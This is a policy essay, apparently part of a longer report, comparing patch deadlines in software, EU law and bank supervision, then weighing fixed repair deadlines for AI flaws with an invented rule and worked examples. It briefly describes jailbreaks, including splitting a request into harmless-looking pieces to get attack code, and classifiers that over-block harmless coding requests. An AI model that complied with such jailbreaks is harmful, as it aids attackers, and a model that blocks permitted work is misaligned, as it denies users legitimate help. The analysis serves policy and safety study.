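On the day PHP released the patch, website operators were working out whether they used PHP and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The PHP project no longer fixes versions older than 8.2, and Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

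### Government deadlines for installing patches

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch their systems according to a new timetable. Its directive, BOD 26-04, sets the deadline by asking four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system over the internet?
- Are attackers known to be using the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control would they gain?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw if all the answers point to the highest risk, and it must also check whether someone has already broken in. Other combinations of answers allow three, 14 or 60 days, or let the agency wait for its next major upgrade, according to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*. Under the 2021 directive that this one replaces, agencies usually had two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were using.

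CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the change because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the patch fixed. The University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attacks began about 90 minutes after WordPress, a popular program for building websites, released an emergency patch on 17 July. An agency that patched on the third day would have met CISA's deadline but still been exposed for most of three days.

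Even so, many agencies may struggle to patch flaws in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage it, and he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. CISA had found that only 1% of flaws at one large agency would get a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Sorting flaws this way could free staff to work on the urgent ones.

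The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch yet. The directive sets a deadline for agencies to install patches but doesn't directly limit how long software makers take to write them.

CISA required agencies to report their progress under the 2021 directive but did not penalise those that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Cloud companies that sell to the government may face more pressure, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves their services, is making them adopt matching rules by 7 December.

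The deadline can also change if the facts change, such as when an agency takes a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Disconnecting the system contains the problem, but the agency still needs to patch the system before reconnecting it.

### How long do organisations take to patch?

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which CISA officials cited when they announced the directive, found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That median presumably leaves out the flaws that were never fully fixed, which were the majority, so the typical flaw stayed open for longer than 43 days.

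In a 2024 report, the security company Bitsight used a different method, scanning the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations, and found much longer repair times. Flaws on CISA's list took a median of 174 days to fix, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies, which had to follow CISA's deadlines, were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. This suggests that deadlines can speed up repairs even without fines, although agencies may already have had better security teams.

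The repair times companies report depend on when they start counting. In April 2026, cPanel, which makes software for managing websites, fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass its login. The fix came about 28 hours after the company confirmed a "verified and reproducible report", according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940*. But a researcher had apparently reported the flaw about two weeks before the fix, and attackers may have been using it for up to 64 days, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). OpenAI's figure of one business day to repair ChatGPT Agent also counts from a confirmed attack. cPanel says more than 98% of servers now run an updated version.

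### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notice, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

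Companies can therefore put off the final report on an exploited flaw for as long as the repair takes, as they can under the EU's code of practice for AI models. From December 2027, the Act will also require companies to fix flaws "without delay", but it sets no limit in days.

According to the law firm Freshfields, companies must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. If a company had sold PHP in the EU, Calif's report in August would not have started the 24-hour reporting period. The attempt on 17 October might have started it, if the company had heard about the attempt and the evidence showed that it succeeded.

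The Act does make clear where to send a warning. OpenAI emailed its notice about the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs, whereas companies covered by the Act use one website, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. ENISA normally sees each report at the same time as the national team that receives it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

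On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, each while testing unreleased models. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

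The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are intended to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record.

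Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

A 90-day deadline would be hard to apply to the December discovery. Such deadlines work best when one company can write a patch and send it to everyone. Thousands of companies may have built an algorithm into their browsers, payment systems and computer chips, and all of them have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so even the companies that found the weaknesses expect to need months. Publishing the methods after 90 days would probably help attackers more than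 hurry the slowest organisations.

Telling one government first also disadvantages other countries. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could exploit a weakness while other countries are still repairing it. Those countries depend on the US to decide how much to tell them.

### How bank examiners get problems fixed

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank must tell its supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. But the supervisor itself usually has to find weaknesses in how the bank is run.

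Examiners study a bank's records, question its staff and write up what they find. If the bank must correct a weakness, the Fed and the OCC call that weakness a "matter requiring attention". The Fed puts the most urgent weaknesses in a separate category, "matters requiring immediate attention".

Banks and their examiners usually both help set repair dates. An OCC finding describes the concern, its cause, its possible consequences and the correction needed, then records the bank's commitment and timetable. Fed examiners can set a date in their letter or ask the bank for a plan with dates. A bank can ask for more time, and examiners decide whether its reason is good enough.

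Examiners are supposed to close a finding only after checking that the repair works. The OCC marks a finding as "pending validation" when the bank says it has finished the repair but examiners haven't confirmed it. With a similar label, outsiders could have seen how much of the Fable 5 suspension went to Anthropic's repair and how much went to government approvals.

If a bank doesn't make enough progress, its supervisor can move to a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that is usually confidential and that courts can't enforce. The next step is a formal order, which is normally public and can lead to fines. In 2020, regulators ordered Citigroup to improve its risk management and data, and the OCC fined it $400 million. In July 2024, the OCC and the Fed fined it another $136 million because it had made too little progress.

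Supervisors can also restrict a bank's business until it fixes a problem. In February 2018, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The order called for an outside review of the bank's improvements by 30 September 2018, but the Fed didn't lift the limit until June 2025. Wells Fargo could keep serving its customers throughout, so it was under less pressure than Anthropic during the Fable 5 suspension.

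Most findings by bank supervisors are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how long one remains unresolved. Silicon Valley Bank is an exception because, after the bank failed, the Fed published a detailed review of how it had supervised the bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

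| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings about SVB's plans for a cash shortage |
| May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They lower its governance rating and start work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding about its models of interest-rate risk |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion in a day |
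| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close the bank |

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's review, published in April 2023, found that examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. They had spent more than seven months on the memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they finished it. Some staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

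SVB also showed that a bank can meet a risk limit without reducing its risk. In April 2022, its model indicated that changes in interest rates could hurt the bank more than its own rules allowed. Managers left the bank's bonds and deposits as they were and changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the result back within the limit.

It is unclear whether faster escalation would have saved SVB. The bank had already bought most of the bonds when examiners issued their findings in November 2021, and selling them would have meant accepting losses. But an order in early 2022 would have given it a year to raise money or reduce its risk. In March 2024, GAO recommended that the Fed adopt clearer criteria for when examiners should escalate. These would work as a deadline for both the supervisor and the bank.

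### Fewer findings after 2025

Regulators have since changed what examiners should look for. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed limiting matters requiring attention mostly to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November, the Fed published similar instructions for its examiners, who are to close findings promptly once a bank has fixed the problem and to rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the repair if those auditors do satisfactory work.

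Supporters argue that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and paperwork. Many of the 31 findings at SVB had little to do with the bonds and deposits that brought it down, which is some evidence for this view. A bank with fewer findings might also fix the important ones sooner.

The risk is that examiners will miss early signs of trouble. In early 2022, an examiner might have struggled to prove that SVB's weak governance, which later mattered a great deal, would cause large losses. The Fed also changed its ratings in November 2025 so that a large bank with one mildly deficient rating can still count as "well managed". SVB's only deficient rating in August 2022 was for governance, so under the new rule it would have counted as well managed seven months before it failed.

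### Dated intervals

The SVB intervals start with the three urgent findings of May 2022. The table omits the cryptographic weaknesses because the dates of their discovery and of the first message to the government are unclear.

| | PHP flaws | SVB's governance findings |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | More than ten years before the repair | Unclear |
| Discovery | First signs in 2024; working attack by 11 August 2026 | By May 2022 |
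| Notification | 11 August 2026 | May 2022 |
| Notification to acknowledgement | Apparently the same day, when the repair became a priority | Unclear |
| Notification to containment | 71 days (21 October), when some operators took their websites offline | None known |
| Notification to remediation | 71 days (21 October) for supported versions | Apparently incomplete when the bank failed after nine to ten months (10 March 2023) |
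| Notification to closure | No formal closure | None before the bank failed |
| Notification to public disclosure | 70 days (20 October), by leak | About 11 months (28 April 2023) |

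## The case for and against fixed repair deadlines for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the software industry's 90-day limit for fixing jailbreaks or correcting agents that break into other people's computers. In late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked for stricter rules, but mostly for testing, waiting periods and government power to block models.

A fixed repair deadline would probably work for ordinary software bugs in AI products, but it would work badly for jailbreaks and faults in how a model behaves. The case is stronger for requiring developers to contain a problem quickly and governments to decide quickly whether a repair is good enough.

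### The argument for a deadline

People can exploit a flaw until somebody contains or repairs it, so faster repairs should reduce harm. But a developer earning money from a faulty product has a reason to delay, and a government that has already suspended the product has little reason to hurry. If the law set a date in advance, neither side could use delay to win concessions. Customers could plan around the date, and outsiders could check whether the developer met it.

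The argument about harm depends on the flaw staying open during the repair. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5, nobody could use the jailbreak, and each extra day of repair only prolonged the outage for customers. Grok subscribers could still undress people in photographs until X announced its wider block, so each day of delay meant more victims. In both cases, a containment deadline would have done more to limit harm than a repair deadline. Neither deadline would do much to limit harm from open-weight models, because developers can't enforce restrictions on copies that other people hold. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to dangerous models, excludes open-weight models for this reason.

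Legal duties seem to change what companies do. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state data breach laws, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the duty discouraged careless security. Those laws did not require repairs, so a reporting deadline may achieve some of what supporters want from a repair deadline.

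In the June talks over Fable 5, Anthropic ended up promising much more than a fix, which supports the point about concessions. However, a deadline that applied only to the developer would have made Anthropic's position worse, because officials could have waited for the date to approach and then asked for more. For that reason, the government would need a deadline too.

Developers also gain from delay. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that gave US safety investigators confusing answers and denied that their cars had defects. One of them later recalled cars for the problem investigators had identified. A deadline alone wouldn't have helped, because a company can send a confusing answer on time.

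In June, customers had no date to plan around. On the seventh day of the suspension, Mowshowitz put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly below even in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #173*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. A deadline for Anthropic's repair would have only partly solved this problem, because the government also had to approve the repair. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers warn customers in their contracts that access may stop, and arrange fallback systems beforehand. A hospital with a fallback can cope without knowing when the model will return.

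Deadlines would make performance measurable only if they all started from the same event. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and found that their time limits, where they had any, were not comparable. South Korea's guidance for financial companies, for example, requires a report as soon as there is a concern that an incident may occur. A Korean bank could therefore look slower than a company elsewhere whose time limit starts only after harm occurs.

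### The argument against a deadline

A jailbreak may have no complete fix, so a developer facing a fixed deadline might block many harmless requests or patch only the example that officials know about. If nobody knows what caused the problem, the developer can't honestly promise a repair date.

Mowshowitz argued during the suspension that Anthropic had only two ways to close the Fable 5 jailbreak completely. It could stop trying to block similar requests or remove much of the model's ability to code. A programmer trying to fix a flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it may ask the same question, and a classifier can't reliably tell them apart.

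Less than two weeks later, Anthropic had a classifier that it said blocked almost every attempt but also flagged more harmless coding requests, which is the trade-off Mowshowitz described. Anthropic therefore could not have obeyed a law that demanded a complete fix by a certain date, but it might have met a deadline for reducing the jailbreak's success rate to a stated level.

It is less clear that deadlines cause developers to block harmless work. Officials published no repair deadline in June, but Anthropic still released a stricter classifier because having its best models offline already put it under enough pressure. A deadline would add the most pressure when the faulty product is still on sale.

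Unknown causes are a bigger problem for fixed deadlines. Wei and Heim note that engineers can patch security flaws, whereas AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. Anthropic knew by 4 August what Mythos 5 had done in UK AISI's July hacking test. A 90-day deadline from that date would have expired on 2 November. Research the institute published ten days earlier only partly explained the cause of the model's behaviour. Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the model or by claiming to have fixed something it didn't fully understand.

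O'Brien and colleagues imagine a similar situation, in which attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company removes the model from sale, trains new defences and restores access only after testing them, so the date of the model's return depends on the tests. They also point out that Microsoft withdrew an early chatbot, Tay, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew another, Galactica, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many customers rely on it.

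There is also good evidence that hurried repairs can be superficial. In July, OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory service in about a day, and its agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. No law had set a deadline, so OpenAI's wish to restart its tests was probably enough to cause the mistake. The PHP developers also had no deadline, but they left one flaw unrepaired for about two years.

A repair deadline, like a reporting deadline, could discourage developers from looking for flaws. Wei and Heim say that a reporting system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because companies withhold information that could lead to a fine. India has tried to avoid this. Its AI governance guidelines call for a national database where companies can report incidents without the threat of a penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power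 Jurisdictions*.

### What researchers and AI companies have proposed

Most research has focused on getting reports to the government. Wei and Heim think developers may need to report severe incidents shortly after discovering them and add details later. They say Longpre and colleagues (2025), who work on how outsiders can disclose flaws in general-purpose AI, support a standard format for reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template for recording the model's version, how people were using it and which safeguards it had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests asking for more supporting documents when an incident is more severe.

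Leaders of AI companies have mostly written about testing models before release. On 10 June 2026, two days before the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that he based the idea on the FAA's approval of aircraft.

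In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Leaders at the three companies disagreed about how much power the US government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

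In Congress, a bipartisan House bill called the FRONTIER Act would make leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She thought they would need, among other things, a legal duty on companies to fix the deficiencies evaluators find. That duty is the closest of these proposals to a repair deadline, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

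### Amodei's 60- to 90-day pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block a model's training or release. He still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether.

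The pause sets a minimum wait before a developer can use a new model to build its successor, while a repair deadline sets a maximum time for fixing a flaw. If a developer finished training a model on 1 March and the pause started that day, it could use the model to build the next one from 30 April under a 60-day pause, or from 30 May under a 90-day pause. Testers would have that time to find flaws.

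But the pause wouldn't make the developer fix anything. If testers found a serious flaw on day 59 of a 60-day pause, the developer could start using the model the next day unless the government blocked it. A block would force a repair, but it could also lead to another negotiation like the one in June unless the law said what the developer had to do to get the block lifted.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day pause for itself, which is shorter than Amodei recommends and which it may lengthen. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), saw the difference as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to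 Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if its safety work isn't far enough along by January. This suggests extra time can lead to repairs even without a deadline for each one. The evidence is weak, though, because the figure doesn't show how serious the issues were, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress.

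Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want developers to pass a test proving that their safeguards work, however long that takes, before their models cross each new threshold of capability. By early December, Congress had passed no law based on any of these ideas.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who defended the Fable 5 suspension in June, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules they can afford and start-ups can't. He wrote that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

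Repair deadlines would also be harder for small companies to meet. Anthropic has a team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock, whereas a start-up with five employees might miss a 24-hour deadline because no one was working overnight. Exempting small companies would solve that, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. It would make more sense to set deadlines by how much harm a flaw could do than by the size of the company.

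Working without fixed rules also has drawbacks. Some technology executives had backed President Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. By late June, AI executives were saying that his improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). A start-up with one product would probably find it harder than Anthropic to survive an 18-day shutdown with no stated end date.

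Other critics doubt that AI companies should shape the rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Olson reports that sceptics reject METR as an independent evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Under a repair deadline, someone has to certify that the repair works, and a competitor would have good reason to object if the certifier was close to the developer.

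Amodei also says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Liability would make a repair deadline work better, because a developer with 30 days to fix a flaw would have a reason to finish early if it might have to compensate anyone the flaw hurt in the meantime.

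### Compromises between a fixed date and no date

A law could set deadlines for acknowledging and containing a problem but not for repairing it. O'Brien and colleagues list ways to contain a problem without a shutdown, such as banning certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing a feature or forbidding high-risk uses. A developer that could choose among these would be less likely to cut off every customer, as Anthropic did in June. But under such a law, a developer could leave a product restricted for months and never repair it.

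Deadlines could also depend on severity, as they do when US agencies install security patches. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about severity in June, so a rule would have to specify whose rating counts. The government's rating could apply at first, followed by an independent review within a few days.

A government could state in advance what test a developer must pass to get an order lifted. This would make it harder for officials to keep adding demands, and it would address the worry in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that governments might make such decisions in secret. Officials could choose a bad test in the first few days, so they should be able to change it once if they publish the reason.

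Extensions would help with repairs that prove harder than expected. A developer would have to publish why it needs more time, without explaining how the attack works. Google requires software makers that want extra time to name the day they will finish. An AI developer that doesn't know the cause of a problem can't do that, but it could publish what it has tried and when it will next report.

It would be better to let an agency set repair deadlines than to write them into a statute. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and a slow legislature would struggle to correct a deadline that turned out to be wrong.

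### An invented rule

The rule below combines these ideas with a fixed repair deadline. It applies to severe flaws in hosted models.

| Step | Who has to act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Developer | 24 hours from notification |
| Contain the problem | Developer | 72 hours from notification |
| Repair the cause | Developer | 30 days from notification |
| Extend the repair deadline | Developer, with published reasons | 30 more days, once |
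| Decide whether the repair passes | Government | 7 days after the developer submits it |

To test a repair, government testers make 3,000 attempts to exploit the flaw, including variations the developer hasn't seen. The repair passes if no more than 1% of the attempts succeed. The testers also send 10,000 harmless requests, and the repaired product may block at most 1% more of them than before. A developer that misses the deadline has to switch off the affected feature until a repair passes.

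At 09:00 on Monday 1 March, a government tester reports a bug in an agent that browses the web. The bug lets a stranger take over a user's accounts, and the attack works half the time. The developer replies within an hour, stops the agent from using logged-in accounts that afternoon, and submits corrected code on 3 March.

The test is easy. If the bug were still there, ten attacks in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5^10) of all failing. None of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, and the agent blocks no more harmless requests than before. The government has to decide by 10 March.

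The developer met its own deadlines so easily that they probably made no difference. The government's seven-day limit was the most useful part of the rule, since it got the feature back to customers. A slower developer might have taken 30 days to finish a two-day repair, so a shorter limit for software bugs would be reasonable.

On the same morning, another tester reports a jailbreak that gets a coding model to write attack software by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The developer tightens its classifier within three days and then trains a new one.

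| Day | Safeguard | Original wording succeeds | New wordings succeed | Extra harmless requests blocked | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old classifier | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| 3 | Old classifier, tightened | 2% | 8% | 6% | No |
| 30 | New classifier, strict setting | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% | No |
| 30 | New classifier, lenient setting | 0.5% | 3% | 0.9% | No |
| 60 | Improved classifier | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | No |

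In this example, all 3,000 test attempts use new wordings. The containment deadline helps a lot, because the jailbreak's success rate falls from 40% to 8% within three days. But on day 30 the developer can meet either limit but not both. It gets an extension and improves the classifier, but narrowly misses both limits on day 60, so the rule requires it to switch off coding for everyone.

Withdrawing a coding tool because a jailbreak works 1.4% of the time, when the limit is 1%, would be a poor decision. Millions of people could lose the tool over a small difference in risk. Suppose the developer bans an account after ten attempts at the jailbreak, and each attempt has an independent chance of working. An attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, at the 1% limit, and about 13% at 1.4%.

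A weaker test would instead let the developer meet the deadline with a superficial repair. If testers tried only the original wording, the lenient classifier would pass on day 30 even though 3% of reworded attempts still worked.

The rule would handle the jailbreak better if day 30 were a deadline for the government's decision. Officials would have to publish whether they accept the remaining risk, keep some restrictions or want the feature switched off, and review that decision every 30 days. They might accept the improved classifier on day 60 if the developer also kept banning repeat offenders. Customers still couldn't be sure what officials would decide, but they would know when to expect the next decision.

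The 1% limits would remain guesses. The nuclear industry has data to base its limits on, but nobody has comparable data on how often people try a given jailbreak or how much damage they do when it works. An agency could start with provisional limits and publish the results of each test, leaving out details that would help attackers, so that it has better evidence when it revises the rule.
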